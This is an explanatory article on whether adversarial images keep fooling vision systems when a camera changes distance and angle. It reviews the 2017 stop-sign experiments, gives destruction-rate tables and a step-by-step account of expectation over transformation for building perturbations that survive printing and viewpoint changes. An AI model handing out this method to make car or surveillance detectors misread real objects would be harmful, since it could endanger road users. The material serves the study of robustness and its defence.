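# Do Adversarial Images Survive Changes of Distance and Viewpoint? Testing Their Threat to Deployed Vision Systems

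## What does it mean for an adversarial image to survive a change of distance or angle?

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a computer vision model gives a wrong answer about it. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, shows a typical example, a picture plainly of a tabby cat that Inception v3 labels a desktop computer. Inception v3 is a neural network that sorts photographs into ImageNet categories. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first reported the effect for deep neural networks. Simpler models had already shown the same weakness. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, cites adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004.

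Most early research altered digital image files directly. A camera on a car or above a street instead photographs a real object several times, from different distances and angles. A perturbation "survives" if it still makes the vision system give the wrong answer in the later pictures. This matters for security because an attacker who sticks a printed pattern on a sign cannot control where the camera will be.

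### Examples, attacks and models

A classifier is a model that assigns a probability to each of its possible labels and gives the whole image the most probable one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, start with a clean image that the classifier labels correctly. They define an adversarial example as an image that looks the same as the clean one to a person but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The difference between the two images is called the adversarial perturbation.

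Finding one is an optimisation problem. Write the clean image as a list *x* of *d* pixel values, each between 0 and 1, and let *P*(*y*|*x*) be the probability that the classifier assigns to label *y*. The attacker picks a wrong label *y*ₜ and looks for an altered image *x′* that solves the following, in the form that Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, give as standard:

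$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\ \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

The first part raises the probability of the wrong label. The bound ε (epsilon) keeps the change small. With *p* = ∞ it limits how much any single pixel value can change, and with *p* = 2 it limits the straight-line distance between the two images. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε at or below 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, because people see a change of that size as faint noise, if they notice it at all. An attack that aims for a chosen wrong label is called targeted. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do, so the attacker can instead lower the probability of the right one.

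Attackers usually solve the problem with gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel affects the model's error. The fast gradient sign method of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) moves every pixel by ε in whichever direction raises the error. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and pulls the image back inside the bound after each one. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) presents it as the more powerful method.

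Kurakin and colleagues note that classifiers mislabel adversarial examples far more often than images with much larger random noise. The error therefore depends on a particular arrangement of pixel values, which changes when the camera moves.

Computing gradients requires access to the model. In a white-box attack the attacker has that access in full. NIST calls this a very strong assumption and gives the main reason for making it anyway, which is to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. In a transfer attack the attacker computes the perturbation on one model and tries it on another whose internals are unknown. This can work because different models share some of their mistakes: Szegedy and colleagues found that a perturbation made for one network could also mislead a second network that they had trained on different pictures. Someone attacking a commercial product will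 often have to rely on this. (The literature also says that a perturbation "transfers to the physical world" when it still works in a photograph. That is a separate matter, since there the model stays the same and the picture changes.)

Many deployed systems use a detector rather than a plain classifier. A detector finds objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels it. A car needs one because it has to find a sign before it can read it. YOLO, a widely used detector, divides the image into a grid and outputs for each cell a set of box coordinates, a confidence that an object is present, and a confidence for each possible label. To make a sign disappear, an attacker must suppress every box that might detect it, and these boxes come at different scales. NIST gives this as the reason detectors are harder to attack than classifiers, and *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically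 Optimized Clusters* (2025) makes the same comparison. A result on a classifier that receives a cropped sign may therefore overstate the danger to a system that has to find the sign first.

### From the object to the model's input

*Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 150 papers, describes a physical attack as four steps: computing the pattern, manufacturing it, capturing it with a sensor, and feeding the result to the model. Manufacturing and capture each change the pattern that worked as an image file.

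Printing first shifts the image's colours, and the shift can differ from one print to the next. Distance and angle then determine how many pixels the printed object covers. A sign's width in the image is roughly inversely proportional to its distance, so a sign three times as far away covers about a ninth as many pixels. Turning it 60 degrees away from the camera roughly halves its apparent width. In both cases, fine detail in the pattern blurs together, and enlarging the image afterwards does not restore it. Light and shadow also change the brightness of the remaining pattern.

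The camera also changes the image. Its lens blurs and distorts, its sensor records raw measurements with some noise, and its image signal processor turns those measurements into an ordinary colour image, smoothing noise and sharpening edges. This last stage can destroy an adversarial pattern, amplify one or create one that was not there, but Phan, Mannan and Heide (2021), in *Adversarial Imaging Pipelines*, point out that attacks had mostly assumed it leaves the pattern alone. To demonstrate its effect, they computed small changes to raw sensor data that were meant to mislead a classifier behind one camera processor but not the same classifier behind others. The changes misled the classifier behind the targeted processor in 92% of cases. Two cars with identical recognition software but different cameras could therefore classify the same sign differently. After the camera has processed the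 image, software usually crops it or resizes it to the dimensions the model requires, which changes the pixel grid again.

The usual digital test skips this whole path, because the researcher computes *x′* and passes its exact pixels straight to the model. Kurakin and colleagues observed in 2016 that all earlier work on adversarial examples for neural networks had assumed an attacker with such direct access. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) still lists this as the assumption that is hard to meet in the real world.

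"Adversarial Examples in the Physical World" tested whether adversarial images still work after being printed and photographed. The researchers printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and found that a large fraction of the adversarial images still fooled Inception v3. They held the camera roughly square to the page, in normal indoor light. Software then used markers in the corners of the page to straighten each photograph and cut out the images at their original size. This procedure tests the effects of the printer and camera, but it undoes most of the effect of distance and angle before classification, although it cannot restore detail lost in the photograph.

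Athalye and colleagues have a compact way of writing the difference. The attacker controls *x′*, and the classifier receives *t*(*x′*), where *t* is a transformation: any change that takes place between the object and the model's input. A moving camera applies a different *t* in every frame. If *T* is the range of transformations under study, together with how often each occurs, then one measure of survival is

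$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\,C(t(x'),\, y_{adv})\,\right]$$

where *C* equals 1 when the model gives the attacker's chosen label *y*ₐ𝒹ᵥ and 0 otherwise. They call this adversariality. In plain terms it is the share of sampled views in which the attacker gets the label he wanted. Kurakin and colleagues count from the other side with the destruction rate: of the adversarial images that work as files, the share that the model labels correctly again after the transformation. The two figures need not add up to 100%, since a transformed image can lose the attacker's label and still get some other wrong one. Both depend entirely on *T*. A perturbation with an adversariality of 95% over small rotations may have one near zero over changes of distance, and "it survives" means little until someone says what it survived.

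### The dispute of July 2017

In July 2017, a group at the University of Illinois argued that adversarial images need not worry the makers of self-driving cars. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) photographed perturbed stop signs from several distances and angles and reported that a detector still recognised the signs in most of the pictures. They reasoned that a car approaching such a sign would misread it briefly, if at all. They accepted that someone might yet construct a perturbation that works under most viewing conditions, but thought that otherwise adversarial examples might be only "a curiosity with little practical impact". On July 17, OpenAI published a post in which Athalye disputed "a claim from last week". He acknowledged that ordinary adversarial images fail under even a slight zoom, but showed images that kept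 their wrong label across random changes of scale and rotation. The method used to make them was later named expectation over transformation (EOT), because it optimises the average effect of a perturbation over many sampled transformations.

The two sides were largely answering different questions, so this was not clearly a win for the second. Later writing on the subject also often fails to distinguish those questions.

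### Four separate questions

- Does a given perturbation survive a given range of views?
- Can anyone build a perturbation that does?
- Does the model fail at some viewpoints even when nobody has altered the object?
- Does a failure of the model change what the whole system does?

The Illinois experiments test whether particular perturbations survive. The methods that produced these perturbations optimise for a single view, so a failure from two metres away is little evidence of what an attacker could achieve by optimising for many views from the start. A success is equally limited as evidence, since Kurakin and colleagues found that many perturbations survive a printer and a phone camera, but a year later Lu and colleagues used the same family of methods and found that most of the effect vanished with distance.

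One example is enough to show that someone can build a surviving perturbation, which is why Athalye's reply could be so short. But that example survives only a limited range of transformations. Athalye and colleagues report that a wider range generally requires a larger perturbation. For instance, an image needs less change to survive rotations of up to 30 degrees than to survive rotation, shifting and rescaling together. If the range is wide enough, the attacker may have to accept a pattern that people can see.

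Recent measurements suggest that an attack's success can vary widely with distance and angle. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) attached printed adversarial patches (patterns confined to one area of an object) to seven objects, including a stop sign, a laptop and a book, and took about 305 photographs of each scene from different positions. The attack was white-box, against a modern classifier. The patches produced the attacker's label in 45% of all photographs. Within one metre, they succeeded 63% of the time nearly head-on but only 0.2% of the time from more than 45 degrees to the side. Between one and three metres, the steep angles unexpectedly did better than the head-on ones, at 67% against 61%, though this may only reflect which objects happened to be in each group of photographs. By contrast, *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports clothing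 that evaded an undefended person detector at an average rate of 99% across distances. Both results show that such attacks can work, but they describe very different threats.

A surviving perturbation also doesn't show how the model behaves when there is no attack. In the 2017 stop-sign experiments, the detector found unaltered printed signs in 65% of photographs taken from half a metre and in 28% of those taken from a metre and a half. If a perturbed sign goes undetected from the longer distance, the detector would probably have missed it anyway. When any error counts as a successful attack, Yuan and Zhang correct for this by subtracting the failure rate of the same object without a patch, in the same views. The problem is much smaller for targeted attacks, because a model almost never gives an unaltered image the attacker's chosen label by accident. In the simulations of Athalye and colleagues,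 this happened in about 0.01% of sampled views. A model can also be reliable on clean objects from every side and still be open to attack. When Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball, the classifier labelled the plain versions correctly in every photograph but got most photographs of the altered versions wrong.

The system around the model also matters, because a car does not have to act on a single frame. Lu and colleagues proposed a rolling majority vote, in which the software registers a stop sign if most of the recent frames contain one. They argued that a car would collect many correct frames from far away before it came close enough for the perturbation to work. This is a sensible defence against scattered errors, but if a perturbation held for the whole approach, the wrong answer would win the vote. They also remark that natural detector errors look random while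 adversarial effects are consistent. How much the vote protects therefore depends on how wide a range of views a perturbation can survive, which is disputed. Surveillance raises the same issue with more parts, because such a system may track a person from frame to frame and combine an ordinary camera with an infrared one. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) concludes that researchers should judge the entire pipeline and not the isolated model.

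Fooling the model in most frames may have no effect on the system's decision if another sensor or an earlier frame has already determined it. An image that fools the model only from a narrow range of views can be enough if the system makes its decision within that range.

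## Why do ordinary adversarial perturbations fail when the camera moves?

Because Kurakin and colleagues kept the camera nearly square to the page and straightened the photographs afterwards, their results mainly show what a printer and a camera do to a perturbation. The formula for their destruction rate is:

$$d=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv},y^k)}\;C(T(X^k_{adv}),y^k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{n} C(X^k,y^k)\;\overline{C(X^k_{adv},y^k)}}$$

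Here *X*ᵏ is the *k*-th clean image, *y*ᵏ its correct label, *X*ᵏ with the subscript *adv* its adversarial version, and *T* the transformation. *C* equals 1 if the classifier gives the correct label and 0 if not, and the bar swaps the two values. The denominator is the number of images that the classifier gets right when clean and wrong when perturbed. The numerator is the number of those that it gets right again after *T*. If there are 50 such images and the classifier labels 20 of them correctly when their adversarial versions are photographed, the destruction rate is 40%.

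The experiment compared three attacks, using 102 randomly chosen images for each setting. The fast attack is the single-step gradient sign method. The basic iterative attack repeats that step many times, changing each pixel by one brightness level at a time. The least-likely-class attack takes the same small steps towards the label to which the classifier assigned the lowest probability.

| Largest change per pixel (out of 255) | Fast | Basic iterative | Least likely class |
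|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

*Destruction rates after printing and photographing.*

The least-likely-class attack was the most effective on image files but the least effective once they were printed and photographed. At the largest setting, the classifier correctly labelled only 1% of the attacked files, but 60% of their photographs. It correctly labelled 71% of the photographs of clean images, so the attack had little effect left. The fast attack was cruder but survived better, as the classifier correctly labelled only 36% of its photographs, compared with 80% of the clean ones.

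Kurakin and colleagues then kept only the images on which an attack had already worked with high confidence. Although this should have favoured the attacker, the destruction rate for the basic iterative attack at the largest setting rose from 40% to 60%. They suggest that iterative methods reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixel values, which the camera then disrupts. They did not test this directly, but a further experiment on 1,000 image files fits it. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the fast and basic iterative examples, while blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80–90% of the iterative ones. Those three changes disturb the differences between neighbouring pixels, which a change of brightness mostly leaves intact because it shifts all the pixels together.

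### Small shifts, crops and zooms

A moving camera also changes an object's position and size in the picture. Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) studied such changes on image files in *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*. They searched for the smallest perturbation that pushed the correct label out of a classifier's top five guesses, then cropped the perturbed picture to the object and resized the crop to fill the classifier's input. For AlexNet, an early deep classifier, top-five accuracy was 78.4% on clean pictures, 0.5% on perturbed pictures and 78.0% on perturbed pictures after cropping.

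Cropping also removes distracting background, which could have helped the classifier by itself. A further test therefore used pictures that contained little except the object, and shifted the frame without changing the scale. Accuracy rose from 1.8% to 76.8%, so a change of position was enough to make most of the perturbations fail.

These recoveries look more dramatic than they are, because the smallest perturbation that works barely fools the model, so almost any weakening brings the correct label back. When Luo and colleagues instead fixed the perturbation at a size that people can barely see, cropping improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. For the minimal perturbation to work after the crop, an attacker had to make it about five times as large with one method and five to eight times as large with another.

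Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016), in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, tried each change separately on 10,000 perturbed images of handwritten digits, 28 pixels square, all of which had fooled the network. Cropping away a one-pixel strip and resizing restored the correct answer for 78% of them, shifting the image sideways by one pixel for 65%, a slight blur for 59%, and random noise for only 28%. Here too the perturbations were the smallest that worked, and one pixel is a large shift for such a small image. The same shift lowered the network's accuracy on clean digits by four points. Graese and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples posed no security threat to text recognition, but that conclusion is too strong because they never let the attacker prepare for the shift.

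For the tabby cat that Athalye published, a far smaller zoom of 1.002 was enough for the correct label to overtake "desktop computer". Inception v3 takes images 299 pixels wide, so this zoom moves the outermost pixels by about 0.3 of a pixel and those near the centre hardly at all. Athalye chose this one picture as a demonstration, but *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) reports a similar result from a larger test, in which enlarging images from 330 to 331 pixels a side could effectively undo both single-step and iterative attacks.

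### The stop-sign experiments

None of these experiments involved a camera approaching an object. To get closer to that situation, Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of stop signs from the passenger window of a car. They used the first 100 to attack the YOLO detector. As a check, they trained a classifier on German traffic signs plus 150 of their own photographs, and used the remaining 30 to attack it.

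They cropped each photograph to the sign and computed three perturbed versions of the crop, one each with the fast sign method, an iterative method with 20 steps, and L-BFGS, an optimiser that looks for a small perturbation producing a chosen output. They set ε to 51 out of 255, about three times the limit that Kurakin and colleagues used, to show that even strong perturbations fail. A detector has no single label to change, so they pushed all its outputs towards zero, which means "nothing here". They then printed the clean and perturbed signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 m and 1.5 m. A4 is much smaller than a road sign, so they considered these distances equivalent to a few metres on the road.

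| Attack computed on | Version | Found at 0.5 m | Found at 1.5 m | Destruction rate at 0.5 m | Destruction rate at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Clean | 65% | 28% | – | – |
| Detector | Fast sign | 57% | 29% | 78% | 82% |
| Detector | Iterative | 29% | 27% | 32% | 86% |
| Detector | L-BFGS | 34% | 33% | 51% | 93% |
| Classifier | Clean | 67% | 30% | – | – |
| Classifier | Fast sign | 47% | 7% | 70% | 22% |
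| Classifier | Iterative | 40% | 20% | 60% | 67% |
| Classifier | L-BFGS | 67% | 34% | 90% | 100% |

Lu and colleagues' main evidence was the iterative attack on the detector, whose destruction rate rose from 32% to 86% as the camera moved back. For the fast sign attack on the classifier, the rate fell from 70% to 22%. They pointed out that the classifier's perturbations had a coarser pattern, which a camera can pick up from further away. They argued that a perturbation works best at one particular distance and loses its effect at others, so moving the camera back does not always weaken an attack.

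For the road test, they printed clean and perturbed signs on 34-by-44-inch posters and fixed them one at a time to a real stop sign. They drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen, running the detector at two frames per second. The detector rarely misread the perturbed signs. In one run it reported a sports ball in two frames, which they attributed to low resolution and ordinary detector error. In the laboratory, the detector labelled a perturbed sign a "toilet" from one angle at about 20 cm, but recognised the clean sign next to it as a stop sign. From other angles, it read both correctly.

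### What the stop-sign numbers support

The rise from 32% to 86% is weaker evidence than it looks. The detector found nearly the same share of iteratively perturbed signs at both distances (29% and 27%), but the share of clean signs it found fell from 65% to 28%. The published rates fit counts of 21 out of 65 and 24 out of 28, which suggests that each rate covers only the signs whose clean print the detector could find at that distance, and so the two rates describe different sets of signs.

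The 28 signs that the detector could still find from 1.5 m may simply have been the easiest ones, in which case it might also have found many of their perturbed versions at 0.5 m. If all 21 of the recoveries at 0.5 m were among these 28 signs, the destruction rate for the same signs would have risen only from 75% to 86%. At the other extreme, the effect of distance could be very large. A sign-by-sign comparison would be needed to tell which is right, but the published table gives only totals.

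The result in the other direction is no more reliable. The classifier set had 30 signs, and the 22% is consistent with two out of nine. If the detector had recognised three more, the rate would have been 56%. Lu and colleagues also scored all the photographs with YOLO, including those of signs they had perturbed to fool the classifier. These rows therefore measure how well an attack transfers from one model to another at two distances, not how the classifier itself would have responded.

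The images that Lu and colleagues attacked also differed from the photographs they tested. They computed each perturbation on a crop in which the sign filled the frame. The detector found only 11% of the clean signs in these crops, but 65% when the signs hung on a wall half a metre away. So even the closest photograph was a different view from the single one used in the attack. They acknowledged that their detector attack was further handicapped because much of it targeted outputs unrelated to stop signs.

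Lu and colleagues suspected another possible explanation for the drive-by result, which is that the camera never came close enough to pick up the perturbation. If so, the perturbation had no effect at any point in the drive, and the car's movement was not what made it fail. The experiments do show that three standard attacks, used without modification, did little to a detector on an approaching car. They did not settle whether an attack could withstand rescaling and changes of view, which the same group still called "moot" that October in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017).

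### Fine detail disappears with distance

The simplest reason a perturbation fails is that the camera can no longer resolve it. In a basic camera model, an object of width *s* at distance *d* covers *fs*/*d* pixels, where *f* is the focal length in pixels. Suppose *f* is 1,000 and a printed pattern of light and dark stripes repeats every 2 cm. With *d* in metres, each repeat covers 1,000 × 0.02/*d* = 20/*d* pixels.

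| Distance | Pixels per 2 cm repeat | Pixels per 20 cm repeat | Pixels across a 75 cm sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 10 | 100 | 375 |
| 5 m | 4 | 40 | 150 |
| 10 m | 2 | 20 | 75 |
| 20 m | 1 | 10 | 38 |

A camera needs at least two pixels per repeat to record the stripes, one for the light stripe and one for the dark, so it cannot record the 2 cm pattern correctly beyond 10 m. The contrast fades gradually because each pixel averages the light that falls on it. If the stripes shade smoothly into each other, about 64% of their contrast remains at 10 m and none at 20 m. Between those distances, the remaining contrast appears as a false, coarser pattern. The sign is still 75 pixels wide at 10 m, so a detector may well find it after the perturbation has gone.

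Shrinking the image or turning the sign also reduces the distance at which the pattern disappears. If software shrinks each frame to a quarter of its width before passing it to the detector, the 2 cm pattern disappears beyond 2.5 m. Turning the sign by 60 degrees halves the apparent spacing of vertical stripes, which reduces their original limit from 10 m to about 5 m. A pattern that repeats every 20 cm, however, would remain in the image up to 100 m in the original set-up.

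Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), three members of the Illinois group, later tested the loss of detail on its own in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They halved the resolution of perturbed images and then enlarged them again. A detector had missed the stop sign in all ten images that each had a small perturbation made for that image alone, but it found all ten signs after this treatment. The treatment had little effect on the much larger perturbations that they had optimised over many views. In one set, the number of signs detected rose only from 1 to 8 out of 110. Losing fine detail can therefore be enough to undo a single-view attack, though ten images is a small sample. They hypothesise that tiny perturbations work by adding up many small numerical effects, while large ones contain something the detector recognises as a pattern.

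More recent physical attacks show that greater distance can weaken or strengthen an attack. In *The Outline of Deception* (2025), printed patches along the edges of traffic signs worked about equally well from different angles but less often from further away, which the researchers tentatively attribute to poorer sampling. *Unleashing the Representational Power of Fourier Shapes for Attacking Infrared Object Detection* (2026) reports the opposite effect of distance for a patch with an optimised outline on a walking person. The patch was highly effective from 25 to 45 m but less so from 15 to 25 m, where the infrared detector picks up more detail of the person. At the longer range, that detail was lost, but the patch's shape was coarse enough to remain detectable.

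### A fraction of a pixel can matter

Distance cannot explain the cat, which lost its wrong label after a zoom that made nothing smaller. The likely cause there is alignment.

Close to a given image, a classifier's score for a label behaves roughly like a weighted sum of the pixel values. If *wᵢ* is the weight on pixel value *i* and *δᵢ* is the change the attacker makes to it, the score changes by about

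$$w\cdot\delta=\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i$$

The fast sign method changes each input value by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight. Every change therefore pushes the weighted sum in the same direction, and the sum shifts by ε times the total of the absolute weights. An input to Inception v3 has 299 × 299 × 3 = 268,203 values, so tiny changes add up to a large one. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its signs are random, so most of the changes cancel. If the weights were equal in size, the typical shift from noise would be smaller by a factor of about 500, the square root of the number of values.

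Shifting the image by a pixel pairs each change with the weight of a neighbouring pixel. If neighbouring weights were unrelated, the shift would weaken the attack as much as scrambling the perturbation. The weights must be partly related, since Luo and colleagues needed perturbations only five to eight times larger to make up for a crop.

A shift of less than a pixel weakens the perturbation in another way, because software computes each new pixel by mixing old ones. At an offset of 0.3 pixels, simple linear mixing takes 70% of one pixel and 30% of the next. If the perturbation alternates between +ε and −ε, mixing reduces it to 0.7ε − 0.3ε = 0.4ε, a loss of 60%. The cat's zoom would do this only near the edges of the picture, so the perturbation would weaken only mildly overall. Since the label still changed, the perturbed image was probably close to the boundary between the two labels, though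 one picture isn't enough to confirm this.

Cropping an adversarial image moves the object as well as the perturbation, yet the classifier still recognises the object. Luo and colleagues proposed that classifiers learn to tolerate changes in an object's position and size because their training pictures show objects in many places and at many sizes, and that this tolerance does not extend to perturbations because they look nothing like those objects. To test this, they split the score of a cropped adversarial image into a part due to the object and a part due to the perturbation, and measured how much the crop changed each. The perturbation's part changed much more in all three classifiers tested. This is good evidence that cropping affects the perturbation more than the object, but weaker evidence that training is the cause, which would require comparing classifiers trained with and without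 such variety. The split also relies on the weighted-sum approximation, which they found to hold only for small changes around an object that the classifier recognises.

A perturbation can work without exact pixel values, which a camera never reproduces. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared photographs of an unchanged object taken 30 seconds apart with three different cameras. On average, 78% of the pixels differed, and the most changed pixel in each pair differed by about 75 levels. Yet most of the fast adversarial images of Kurakin and colleagues survived being photographed. The weighted sum explains both findings, since random differences between photographs largely cancel while a shift disturbs all the terms together. It also fits the results on handwritten digits, where noise restored far fewer correct answers than a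 one-pixel shift.

The two weaknesses seem to be connected. In *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2018), perturbations designed to withstand random noise were also destroyed less often by rotation, blur and JPEG compression, which they were not designed to withstand.

### Are adversarial perturbations always fine detail?

How much a perturbation weakens with distance depends on how fine its pattern is. Many researchers have assumed, plausibly, that adversarial perturbations consist mostly of high frequencies, meaning patterns that change over a few pixels. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet classifiers on pictures containing only fine detail that people can hardly see, and accuracy still exceeded 50%. Such detail evidently helps classifiers on ordinary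 pictures, so an attacker can exploit it. They also found that perturbations against normally trained models tend towards high frequencies.

In *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) argue that researchers had generalised from one dataset. Attacks on models trained on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide, did concentrate in the high frequencies, but on ImageNet they concentrated in the low to middle range. The pattern held across several model designs and image sizes, so they attributed it to the dataset alone. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) finds that the model matters too.

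The stop-sign results therefore do not provide a general rule about distance for a camera on a car. In Lu and colleagues' photographs, the same three attack methods produced fine perturbations for the detector and coarse ones for the classifier. Unless an attacker optimises a perturbation for many views, whether it is fine or coarse depends on the model.

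## How does expectation over transformation make a perturbation that survives?

The attacks in the stop-sign experiments each raised the model's error on one exact image, without accounting for the camera's movement. Expectation over transformation (EOT) accounts for it by having the attacker decide which changes are likely between the object and the model, sample them at random, and adjust the perturbation until it works well on average over the samples.

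In his July 2017 post, Athalye describes this as attacking a large ensemble of classifiers, each of which randomly rescales the picture before labelling it. The later paper treats the rescaling as a transformation of the picture rather than as part of the classifier, but the calculation is the same.

### The objective and its gradient

An ordinary targeted attack raises the log-probability of the attacker's label for a single image *x′*. EOT raises the average of that log-probability over the range of transformations *T*:

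$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\right]$$

Expectation over transformation maximises the log-probability of the attacker's label rather than adversariality, the share of sampled views that get that label. A tiny change to one pixel usually alters no labels, so adversariality stays flat and gives no gradient to follow. The log-probability provides a gradient because it changes smoothly even while the label stays the same.

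The attacker next needs the gradient of this average. He fixes *T* in advance, so the transformations he draws do not depend on *x′*, and the gradient of the average equals the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_{x'}\,\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\right]=\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_{x'}\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))\right]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x'}\log P(y_{adv} \mid t_i(x'))$$

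For a finite list of transformations, the equality holds because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. For a continuous range, the probabilities must also vary smoothly enough. The last expression replaces the full average with an average over *n* randomly sampled transformations. This estimate is noisy but unbiased, and quadrupling *n* halves the noise.

Each step of the attack then runs as follows:

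1. Draw *n* transformations at random from *T*.
2. Apply each one to the current *x′* and pass the results to the classifier.
3. Work out how each pixel of each transformed image affects the log-probability, and trace that effect back through the transformation to the pixels of *x′*.
4. Average the *n* gradients and move *x′* a small step in that direction.
5. Clip the pixel values to the valid range, discard the *n* transformations, and start again with new ones.

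The third step works only if the attacker can differentiate the transformation. For flat pictures, Athalye and colleagues use transformations of the form *t*(*x*) = *Ax* + *b*. The matrix *A* rescales, rotates or shifts the picture by moving and mixing pixels, and *b* adds brightness or noise.

### Why each step needs new samples

An attacker could instead pick a few transformations in advance, say five zooms, and optimise for those alone. An image for Inception v3 has more than 268,000 values, and five zooms impose only five constraints on them, so the optimiser may find a pattern of pixels that works at exactly those zooms and fails between them. Changing the zooms at every step keeps the optimiser from fitting the pattern to a small fixed set.

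An attacker who photographed a sign from a few spots and optimised only for those photographs could end up with a perturbation that fails from other spots. Athalye optimised his image over random transformations and then tested it under new ones, and the classifier still gave it the same wrong label.

In preliminary experiments, Athalye and colleagues found that universal perturbations, single patterns designed to fool a classifier on many images rather than on many views of one image, were also not inherently robust to transformation.

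Athalye also tried changing only the cat's pixels, and could still make a single image that kept its wrong label at all the scales he wanted. This matters for physical attacks because someone who alters an object does not usually control what is behind it.

### Measuring the change as the camera sees it

A single-view attack limits the difference between two image files. Athalye and colleagues instead limit the expected difference after the transformation:

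$$\delta=\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[d(t(x'),\,t(x))\right]$$

Expectation over transformation measures the size of a change by putting the altered and unaltered versions through the same transformation and comparing the results. This makes most sense when *x* is the colour pattern on a solid object. A change to a part rarely in the camera's view then counts for less than the same change to a part usually in view.

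They do not hold this distance under a strict limit. They subtract it from the objective with a weight λ, which is known as the Lagrangian form of the problem:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\log P(y_{adv} \mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\|LAB(t(x'))-LAB(t(x))\|_2\right]$$

LAB is a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. Its designers spaced the colours so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look. The same change in red, green and blue values can be obvious in one colour and hardly visible in another, so distance in LAB is a better guide than distance in RGB to what people will notice.

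The weight λ sets how heavily visible changes are penalized. A higher λ gives a fainter perturbation that works less reliably, and a lower λ gives the reverse. The penalty does not cap the size of the change, so the size differs from one image to the next, and a success rate means little without it. The distance between the original and the perturbed object is averaged over views, so the object can look conspicuous from one side if it looks nearly normal from the others.

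### From flat pictures to solid objects

If *x* is a photograph, *Ax* + *b* cannot describe the change from a front view of a turtle to a back view, because rotating or rescaling the first photograph doesn't produce the second. Athalye and colleagues instead let *x* be the object's texture, the flat colour pattern that a 3D program wraps around its shape. The transformation places the object in a random pose and renders a picture of it.

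For a fixed pose and fixed lighting, the rendered picture can be written as *Mx* + *b*, where *x* holds the texture's colour values. Each row of *M* gives the weights of those values in one screen pixel, and *b* is the background. Suppose a screen pixel falls between two texture pixels and takes 70% of its colour from one and 30% from the other, and shade dims the surface to 80% of its brightness. The screen pixel's value is then 0.56*x*₁ + 0.24*x*₂. A texture pixel on the far side of the turtle has zero weight in every screen pixel of that view.

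If *g* lists how each screen pixel affects the log-probability, the gradient for the texture is *M*ᵀ*g*. In the example, 0.56 of the screen pixel's gradient goes to the first texture pixel and 0.24 to the second. Standard renderers already compute which part of the texture each screen pixel shows, so the researchers modified one to output that information. This gave them *M* and *b* without differentiating the whole renderer. Recomputing both for every new pose was slow, so they averaged over 40 poses at a time and kept up to 32 of them for the next step.

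For objects they meant to print, they added random lighting, camera noise and colour errors. The lighting could halve or double the brightness, and each colour channel could be up to 30% too strong or too weak. The colours of their 3D prints varied from one print to the next, so they had to make the texture tolerate a range of errors instead of correcting for a known one. They predict that a more accurate printer would have allowed a smaller change to the texture.

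### The turtle and the baseball

All the tests used Inception v3 with full access to its gradients, and a random choice of target label.

| Test | Unaltered: correct label | Altered: correct label | Altered: attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images, simulated | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 solid objects, simulated | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| 3D-printed turtle, 100 photographs | 100% | 2% | 82% |
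| 3D-printed baseball, 100 photographs | 100% | 10% | 59% |

*Results of Athalye and colleagues for EOT.*

The flat images were the first 1,000 in the ImageNet validation set, and each figure for them is a mean over 1,000 random transformations per image. The 200 solid objects came from ten 3D models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi, with 20 target labels for each. Results varied much more for the solid objects than for the flat images, with a standard deviation of 21.7 percentage points against 4.4, and the attack did poorly on a long tail of objects.

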